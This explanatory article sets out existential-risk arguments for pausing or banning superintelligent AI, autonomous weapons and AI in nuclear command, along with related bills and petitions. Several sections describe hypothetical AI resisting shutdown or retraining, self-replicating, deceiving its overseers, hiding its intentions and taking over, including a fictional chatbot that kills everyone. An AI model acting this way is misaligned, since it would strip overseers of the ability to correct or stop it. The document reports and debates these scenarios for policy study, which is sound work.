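# Existential-risk arguments for pausing AI and for banning it from weapons and nuclear command

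## What is an existential risk, and what would be banned?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosophers who gave the term this meaning in the early 2000s applied it to engineered plagues and nuclear war as well as to machines. Today people often use it in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers, campaigners and lawmakers believe that AI could cause such a catastrophe, so they want governments to ban one or more of three things: building AI far more capable than people, fielding weapons that pick their own targets, and giving AI a part in the command of nuclear weapons. Each ban addresses a different danger, and a person could support one and reject the others.

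### What counts as existential

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-born intelligent life early, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom classifies risks by how many people they affect, across generations as well as borders, and by how badly they hurt them. A car theft ranks low on both measures. A genocide is crushing for its victims but, on Bostrom's chart, local. An existential catastrophe is crushing and also affects all, or almost all, of the generations that would have followed. The definition does not depend on probability, so two people can agree that AI is an existential risk while one puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other above 90.

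Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe. Bostrom lists three others: humanity survives but never reaches the level of technology it could have reached; it reaches that level, but in a dismal and irreparable state; or it reaches that level in good shape and later permanently ruins its prospects.

Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, gives a shorter definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book of the same name, he defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The interview was for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Ord considers all the futures still open to humanity. Extinction leaves only one, while a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out, leaves a few poor ones. By "humanity" he does not strictly mean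 *Homo sapiens*. He would accept even digital successors as heirs if they could fulfil the same potential, but not successors of very little value. He also does not think that only humans matter, as shown by a passage of his book in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

The US Congress adopted a narrower definition than Bostrom and Ord's when it put the term into federal law in 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, an existential risk is the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". This excludes a permanent tyranny that rules through AI and a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything, both of which Bostrom and Ord count as existential. The AI debate mostly uses the wider sense. Philosophers still argue over the details of the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among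 other things, whether to judge a catastrophe by how the future actually turns out or by how far humanity's prospects fell at the time.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. Some writers set a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of everyone alive in a single disaster. Ord thinks the Black Death may have met this threshold, since it killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide. Civilisation did not collapse even in Europe, and Ord does not think the plague posed an existential risk. No existential catastrophe has happened, so examples have to be hypothetical, such as an asteroid impact that leaves no survivors. Nuclear war is near the border between global catastrophic and existential risk. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale exchange, but says nobody knows.

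### Why extinction is a different kind of loss

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the biggest gap between peace and the first war. He thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom roughly estimates that extinction would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, assuming a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living about a century. That is more than a million lives for every person now alive.

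Even if unborn people don't count in this way, existential risks differ from other dangers because societies can't learn to handle them by trial and error, as they do with most dangers. When a bridge falls, engineers find out why and build the next one to stand. Survivors of a plague or a world war can learn from it too, but extinction leaves no survivors, and people stuck in a permanent dystopia couldn't act on what they learned. So Bostrom concludes that people must get their precautions against existential risks "sufficiently right the first time". He also thinks that few institutions can work like that, and that clumsy attempts could do harm, for instance by helping to justify oppressive security bureaucracies. The case for stopping AI needs several further premises.

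### Three ways AI could be involved

The danger behind most calls to halt AI development is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Companies train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so a system's aims may differ from the ones its makers intended, a fault that researchers call misalignment. Engineers can find and repair this fault in a weak system, but the fear is that a system much more capable than the engineers would work around them. Alex Sobel, the British MP behind a bill on the subject, wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would "resist shutdown, self-improve, and self-replicate", and would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If AI systems take over the design of their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, each generation might arrive faster than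 people could examine the last. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, for whom the combination of recursive self-improvement and misalignment is a central worry.

AI-enabled weapons are dangerous even if they do exactly what their users want. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, describes weapons that could single out people by age, gender, ethnicity or political leaning, on platforms as cheap as small commercial drones. Since such weapons need few personnel, a small group could do harm out of all proportion to its size, which is why FLI classes them as potential weapons of mass destruction. FLI also worries about war between states, because autonomous systems on opposing sides would react to each other faster than people could intervene, and a clash could escalate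 before anyone had decided that it should. Jones calls this hazard "catastrophic", a weaker claim than "existential" as the terms are used above.

Nuclear weapons can already kill on a vast scale, and AI could change the chance that somebody uses them. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and machines that detect an attack, advise leaders, and authorise and transmit orders. An AI system inside it might report missiles that are not there. It might also speed up the process so much that a leader with minutes to decide relies on advice nobody has time to check. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the integration of AI into nuclear command the most serious long-term risk in the military use of the technology. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, treat AI in nuclear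 command separately from swarms of autonomous weapons, and outline six ways AI in, around or directed against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

### What each prohibition would stop

Proposed bans on developing advanced AI usually target superintelligence, so what they would prohibit depends on how they define it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition, concerns systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a much lower bar. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A British draft, the campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial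 Superintelligence Security Bill*, uses a national security test instead of a comparison with human minds. It covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft would also outlaw some steps towards such systems, including deliberately automating AI research.

These rules would first affect the companies that train the largest models, though the American bill covers any person or entity, and the British draft binds the Crown, so the state could not build the banned systems either. Because national laws stop at the border, the sponsors of both texts also want their governments to seek an international agreement. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would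 permanently ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development in general until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.

The prohibition on autonomous weapons depends on the human's role, which military writers describe in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon may find a target but cannot fire until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can call it off. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. A common definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, since the attack can proceed without the supervisor doing anything. FLI's definition refers to attack without "meaningful human control", which leaves room for dispute about whether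 a supervisor with, say, two seconds to object has such control.

FLI wants a treaty that would require member states to keep such weapons out of their own forces. These states would presumably have to police their manufacturers too, since part of the fear is that terrorists could buy cheap drones. Systems that shoot at incoming missiles would stay legal, and so would AI that helps a person to decide. The treaty would have no end date. FLI would prefer an enforcement mechanism but does not insist on one, and cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that has done good without one.

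A ban on AI in nuclear command could be narrow or wide. The narrow version would forbid a machine from ever authorising or launching a nuclear strike and keep a human in the loop for that decision, but AI could still sift the radar and satellite data the human relies on. The wide version would also bar AI from warning and advice, and so would cover a good deal of ordinary software modernisation. Either version would bind only the nine states that have nuclear weapons, along with their armed forces and contractors. Proponents generally want the rule to have no expiry date.

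### Pause, ban and pacing

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a defined activity that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. The best-known request for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI work would have continued, and the laboratories would have used the time to agree on shared safety protocols. By contrast, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

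A ban has no planned end, though it may include conditions for lifting it. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A ban with such conditions can look like a long pause. But if nobody acts, a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023 ends on schedule and training resumes, while a ban stays in force until somebody shows that its conditions have been met.

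Pacing means slowing AI development, or tying each step to safeguards, without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats it as control over when AI above a chosen level of capability appears, in one country or worldwide. The word became current with "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement whose first 1,224 signatories all worked at companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought that separating the development of these tools from a call to use them was one of the letter's cleverest moves, because people could sign without agreeing that the time had come, or even on how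 large the danger is. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". In September a group of state lawmakers went further, urging the laboratories to set up a pacing framework among themselves at once, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

In principle, any of the three prohibitions could be a pause or a ban. Pacing is proposed only for AI development. The table pairs each prohibition with the hazard its supporters have in mind.

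| Prohibition | Hazard | Who must comply | What would end the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing advanced AI | Loss of control over a system more capable than people | AI developers, and in some drafts the state | A date, new safety rules, or scientific consensus and public support; in some drafts, nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | Mass killing by small groups; escalation faster than people can stop it | States that join a treaty, and through them manufacturers | No planned end |
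| AI in nuclear command | Nuclear use through machine error or pressure on leaders | The nine nuclear-armed states | No planned end |

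## How does a risk of extinction become a case for stopping AI?

Nobody can deduce a policy from the bare claim that AI could end humanity. An asteroid could end it too, and governments respond to that danger by watching the sky. People who want governments to stop AI development rely on several further claims, which they seldom set out in one place. Their argument has five premises:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that exceed people at nearly everything.
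2. Nobody can yet assure that such systems would stay under human control.
3. A failure of control could be total and irreversible, so people could not learn from it.
4. Competition keeps any single company or state from stopping alone.
5. Governments could enforce a halt, and people could use the time to make the technology safe.

The conclusion that governments should therefore impose a halt also depends on a judgement, usually left implicit, that a halt would do less harm than the danger it removes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this judgement openly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that under their draft treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and some paths to authoritarian rule would open, but they think that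 racing on would be worse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising form of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades and also employs Scher's team. As Scher and colleagues quote it, their thesis is that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anybody built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding. This does not rule out a safe superintelligence, and in *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers expect that safe designs exist in principle but see no realistic hope of them soon. The case for a halt depends on that expectation, because a delay is only worthwhile if people could use the time to do better.

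### Companies' aims and the problem of control

The leading AI laboratories say openly that they want AI that can do whatever a person can. According to the background note to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, many of them also aim to build superintelligence within a decade. If the companies had no such aim, a ban would be pointless, though little would be lost by imposing it.

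People disagree more about whether the companies can build superintelligence. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Tarassenko cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off and will not come from language models. If LeCun is right, a halt to training language models would not stop the work that leads to superintelligence. Lord Hunt, who had called the debate, argued that lawmakers need not wait for the technology. He pointed to the British committee under Baroness Warnock, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days.

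Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of their effort on the claim about control. Training rewards an AI's outward behaviour and keeps whatever internal machinery produces it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls a comparison with evolution the book's central metaphor. Natural selection in effect rewarded only passing on genes, but it produced people with many different drives, some of whom now use contraception or join monasteries. Nobody could have predicted this from the reward alone. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a chatbot to keep users engaged may get one that pursues a strange variant of that aim. The book illustrates this with a fictional chatbot called Mink. In one version, Mink becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and spends its time talking to artificial partners it has built to be more engaging than people.

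Such a system could cause extinction without hating anyone. MIRI compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that adapts to every obstacle on its way to winning. An AI that could complete long projects in the real world would need the same persistence. For almost any goal it had, people trying to retrain it or switch it off would be obstacles, and extra power and resources would help. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

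Even a fairly critical reviewer, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, grants that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for people to live happily would drive humanity extinct. The reviewer objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to explain and defend their other assumptions.

Even if engineers could guarantee control, superintelligence would still be dangerous in the wrong hands. Scher and colleagues mention wars, economic upheaval, new biological weapons and police states, but they think humanity could probably survive all of those. Without the premise about control, the argument is mostly about who may use a very powerful tool and for what, and governments might handle that with licences.

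### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into Before and After to mark the point at which trial and error would stop working. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so researchers can test it, fail and try again. After, it could do both, so their methods must already work. A participant in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces their illustration. Suppose you make your co-worker Bob mock dictator of your town to find out whether he would abuse a dictator's powers. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away.

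Yudkowsky uses a spaceflight example to make a similar point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could repair faults from Earth. In November 1982, they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact. The error left them unable to correct errors, as would also happen if an AI learned to resist its developers.

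Critics reply that AI does not arrive all at once. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a reviewer, Collier, who argues that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". An alignment researcher in the LessWrong discussion adds that companies keep deploying models with a little more autonomy than the last ones, and that a model that still makes mistakes at everything else would be unlikely to hide its intentions perfectly. In this view, failures would show, and grow, well before any of them could kill everyone. Humanity might explain them all away, but it would still have had many chances to respond. Yudkowsky answers that a continuous process can still be too fast to learn from, as in 1940, when the German army came through the Ardennes forest one battalion after another and France had no time to rebuild its defences.

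The French example shows that people can fail to learn fast enough to stop a gradual disaster, but not that this would happen with AI. The dispute is over whether lessons from weak systems carry over to a system that could take over. Taken strictly, the Before-and-After premise is also hard to test, since a long run of well-behaved models would prove little about the first model able to take over. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in the title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. One defender of the book did name a test, saying that if models had almost no failures on today's safety evaluations, this would shift the defender's expectations, though probably not the overall verdict.

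Without this premise, governments could treat AI roughly as they treated cars and medicines, by letting it develop, investigating accidents and tightening the rules. There might still be a case for a pause after a bad accident, but there would be little case for a general halt before one.

### Why governments, and why a halt

Campaigners now address governments more than companies because competition makes it hard for a worried company to stop alone. Without that competition, they would only need to persuade a handful of executives. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt describes each company speeding up because its competitors do. He reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might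 catch up in around six months.

But states compete too. The more fiercely they do, the stronger the premise about competition becomes, and the harder it is to believe that governments could enforce a halt. In the Lords debate, Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House, and Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. Hunt argues that no nation has an interest in losing control of its own military systems, so states that understood the danger would want to stop together. If he is wrong, careful developers might stop while careless ones carried on, which could be worse than no halt at all.

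Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time" in *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Elsewhere on the site, they concede that monitoring could not last forever and suggest using the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that smarter researchers could solve the problem of control. This plan is the weakest part of the case for a ban. If decades passed without progress, the ban would only have delayed extinction, though most people would still prefer a later extinction to an earlier one.

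### Three arguments in one

People who call the risk "unacceptable" may be making any of three arguments. One is about expected loss (the probability of extinction multiplied by the size of the loss), another is about who bears the burden of proof, and the third is about who gets to decide.

The expected-value argument rests on multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and if Bostrom's unborn generations are also counted, the total far exceeds almost any loss from delay. Scher and colleagues come close to this argument when they ask how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 per cent. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer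 people.

The argument depends on how likely extinction is, and expert estimates vary. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, as saying he would tell governments the risk is 10 per cent over twenty years, and, in April 2024, as putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. Alexander, whose own estimate is below 25 per cent, points out that campaigners make similar claims about falling sperm counts, collapsing birth rates and dying insects, and that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent sure any of them is wrong. A society that overturned everything for each such alarm would have done so dozens of times, and fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people. Alexander still thinks AI deserves more concern than most of these, but admits he has no one-sentence proof.

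Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk of extinction at over 90 per cent. At that level, anyone who wants to survive the next few decades has enough reason to stop AI, whatever they think about future generations, so the argument does not rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. But a reader who puts the risk at 5 per cent needs some other argument.

The burden-of-proof argument does not require an estimate of the probability of extinction. Before a new type of aircraft can fly passengers, its manufacturer has to show regulators that it is safe, and the builder of a nuclear reactor has to do the same. By this rule, a company that wants to build superintelligence must first show that it can keep control of it. If it can't, it may not go ahead, whether the true chance of disaster is 1 per cent or 60. The argument does depend on a credible account of how the harm could happen,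 because otherwise the same rule would apply to ordinary software such as spreadsheets. Regulators would also have to decide how much proof is enough, which in aviation they express partly as a tolerable rate of failure. But they can set a standard without knowing how far a particular design falls short of it.

This argument would work even if humanity could survive a failure of control, since manufacturers have to prove their planes safe even though a crash does not end humanity. The premise that humanity gets only one try creates a problem for it. Aircraft makers prove safety largely through tests and lessons from past crashes. If nobody can test a superintelligence in the conditions that matter, no company could prove its system safe that way, and a halt "until proven safe" would become permanent unless somebody developed a theory good enough to replace the tests.

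The consent argument also needs no estimate of the risk. It holds that a few companies may not gamble with everyone's lives without asking, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would probably succeed. Yudkowsky touched on this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) when he wrote of children who would die without having chosen the risk. Cars and power stations also endanger people who never agreed to them, so defenders have to explain why superintelligence is different. The natural answer is that the harm would be total and irreversible, which relies again on the one-try premise. A ban would also impose a burden on people without their consent, such as patients who would have to wait longer for a cure.

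### What the signatories of 2023 and 2025 endorsed

People often cite the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) in support of a halt. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and proposes no remedy. To mitigate a risk is to reduce it, and "a" global priority can be one of several. The organisers said they aimed to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts were worried. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent and wanted more money for safety research could sign. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed and continued developing AI. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim, because the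 statement compares priorities, not the size of the dangers.

The 2023 signatures are evidence that many experts found the harm credible, which is enough to begin the burden-of-proof argument. But a signatory needs other premises to conclude that AI development should halt. David Krueger, who came up with the idea of a one-sentence statement, has reached that conclusion. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, reports his warning that merely slowing AI development will not be enough.

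The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban and sets two conditions for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives these as strong "buy-in" from the public and a scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". The conditions impose a burden of proof and require something like public consent. Neither specifies a probability, so people who put the risk at 2 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent can both sign. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, reports in *AI Safety Newsletter #65* that the new statement has more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and presents it as building on the earlier ones.

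The statement would require scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be" built safely. This is harder than agreeing that it could be, because it involves predicting how companies would behave under pressure. Both conditions must hold, so neither public support nor proof of safety would be enough on its own to lift the ban. "Not lifted before" makes these minimum conditions, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met. The statement does not specify who would judge the consensus or which country's public has to agree. "Buy-in" is weaker than consent, because a majority can buy in on behalf of a minority that would bear the same risk. The organisers' own poll found that 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent favoured the status quo. The statement does not address competition between states or enforcement, so a government that accepted it would still have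 to work out how to stop everyone else.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Campaigners also use AI developers' own warnings as evidence. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The warnings became blunter in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

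These people know the systems well, and one would expect them to play down the danger. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* argues that AI companies could benefit from such warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, so talk of an all-powerful product was good for business, and a slowdown would suit firms short of money and data centres. The commentator also found Coxon vague about how AI would kill everyone.

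Self-interest better explains a chief executive's grand language than an employee's resignation, and saying "we do not yet have a plan" does little to promote a company. Still, a warning is evidence only of what its author believes, and sincere people can be wrong. Hubinger's remark matters most for the burden of proof, because it means that the developer has not met that burden by its own researcher's account.

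Developers have also drawn a milder conclusion than the campaigners who quote them. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes Amodei's essay of that month: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him, and Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing the lead to China. A campaigner who trusts Amodei about the danger has to explain why he is wrong about the remedy. The usual answer is that his company would lose a lot from a halt. That is fair, but it means accepting that commercial interest shapes what developers say.

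### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares AI with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 essay for the London defence think tank RUSI. Before the first atomic test, Trinity, in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that AI scientists, by contrast, now report that they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. He thinks political leaders have a duty to listen when the builders of a technology give such a warning.

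This is a strong argument about the burden of proof, since even wartime physicists satisfied themselves about the risk before the Trinity test. They did not ask the public, so Trinity is a poor precedent for consent. But "the opposite" could mean either that scientists have calculated the risk from AI and found it high, or that they cannot calculate it. The second is true, because nobody has a theory of superintelligence comparable to the theory of nuclear reactions that the physicists used.

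Browne himself points out that the comparison breaks down in one respect, because a bomb is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He expects superintelligence to do all three, so building it would mean giving the weapon control over itself. He adds that even with people in command of nuclear weapons, the world has avoided disaster only narrowly and with luck. This difference makes AI look worse than the bomb only if the reader already accepts that people would lose control of it.

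The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for enforcement. Alexander quotes the book's claim that "data centers are more dangerous than nuclear weapons" and remarks that its programme is more or less standard arms control, with inspections, limits on materials and, as a last resort, military strikes on states that refuse. AI chips resemble enriched uranium in being hard to make and hard to hide. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that only a few firms can produce advanced chips, and that all the high-end ones depend on a machine made by one Dutch company. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. Even 10,000 chips hidden inside a mountain and running on diesel would need about one tanker of fuel a day.

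Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and they know roughly what level a bomb requires, but nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accept that a ban "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", whereas the nuclear treaties allowed power stations to keep running. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips, while no published paper can make a given amount of uranium more explosive. For this reason, Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that the limit on computing power should fall over time, and he and Soares want to restrict research as well as hardware.

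The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted five states as nuclear powers, and they have kept their bombs. The other states were supposed to abstain, but nine states have the weapons today. A ban on superintelligence would exempt no state, so the strongest would have to give up more than they did under that treaty. Browne thinks they could agree anyway, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. That is true for a government that believes control would fail, but one that doubts this will want the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect cheating to come mainly from governments that regard their own superintelligence as a strategic asset. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Hunt cited in the Lords, is a closer model for a total ban, and more than 98 per cent of the world's states have ratified it. But poison gas was arguably easier for armies to give up, because it had seldom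 gained them much.

Governments also negotiated the nuclear treaties after Hiroshima, when nobody doubted what the weapon could do. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have to persuade governments without a demonstration, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a full demonstration would come too late. The 14-day rule on embryos is a better precedent in this respect, since the committee proposed it well before anyone could break it. But no state expected a military advantage from keeping embryos alive for longer.

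## What have campaigners, lawmakers and companies asked for?

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted the laboratories' six-month pause to be public and open to outside checks, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Neither happened, and within months Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had announced his own AI company, xAI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause "made little sense" at the time because nobody could have used the extra months well. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

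Since then, campaigners have taken their demands to legislatures, and most now want a halt lasting years or indefinitely.

### A moratorium on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders's first bill on the subject, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of data centres but not the training of AI models. Its findings, the section that gives the reasons for the bill, begin with warnings, predictions and plans from ten prominent people. Six of the ten entries concern lost jobs. Only Geoffrey Hinton's, which gives a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes humanity out, plainly refers to extinction. The list also includes a prediction by Oracle's Larry Ellison that constant surveillance will keep citizens on their best behaviour, and Mark Zuckerberg's plan to build a data centre the size of Manhattan.

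A second list collects calls for restraint, including long quotations from the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Sanders also cites Amodei, who said in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

Under the bill, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws meeting eight requirements and expressly ended the moratorium. One requirement is a federal safety review of AI products before release. The others concern jobs, shared wealth, electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union labour. The moratorium would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has very dense or liquid-cooled equipment, whatever its purpose. The Commerce Secretary would have to block exports of chips for AI data centres to countries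 without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would have laws on all eight points.

On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to pause the construction of new data centres, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). Congress has not passed it. The bill addresses the risk of extinction only indirectly. A company could still train a more dangerous model in a data centre it had already finished, and Congress would still have to deal with electricity bills even if it had completely solved the safety problem. The bill makes more sense as a way to get leverage over the industry on many issues at once.

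### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's second bill, which concerns AI systems themselves, was announced on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. The announcement made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, which also describes the House text.

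The Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI", which generally means any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations (individual calculations performed by the chips). The new regulator would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* notes an exception for work that removes dangerous abilities or disables a system.

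The bill's pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president or Congress could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and a president could end it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. Afterwards, companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or make it inoperative, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains.

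The permanent ban also covers certain "precursor" abilities, which Teknófilo lists as substantially speeding up AI research, breaking into protected infrastructure, resisting shutdown, helping people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, self-improvement without human help, and deceiving human overseers. These matter a great deal in practice because companies have already reported AI systems that break into other people's computers, though nobody has yet built a system that everyone agrees is superintelligent.

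Decision-makers at authorised companies, and unauthorised outsiders, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the rules recklessly. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other staff would face a ten-year ban from the industry, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to pursue international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world.

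In an announcement published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors argue partly from the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its technology outran its safeguards, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise, and they present the Act as a way to hold the companies to their word. That argument will appeal to people who have no view on the probability of extinction. But the companies promised to stop under conditions they would judge themselves, whereas the Act would stop them first and leave the judgement to a regulator.

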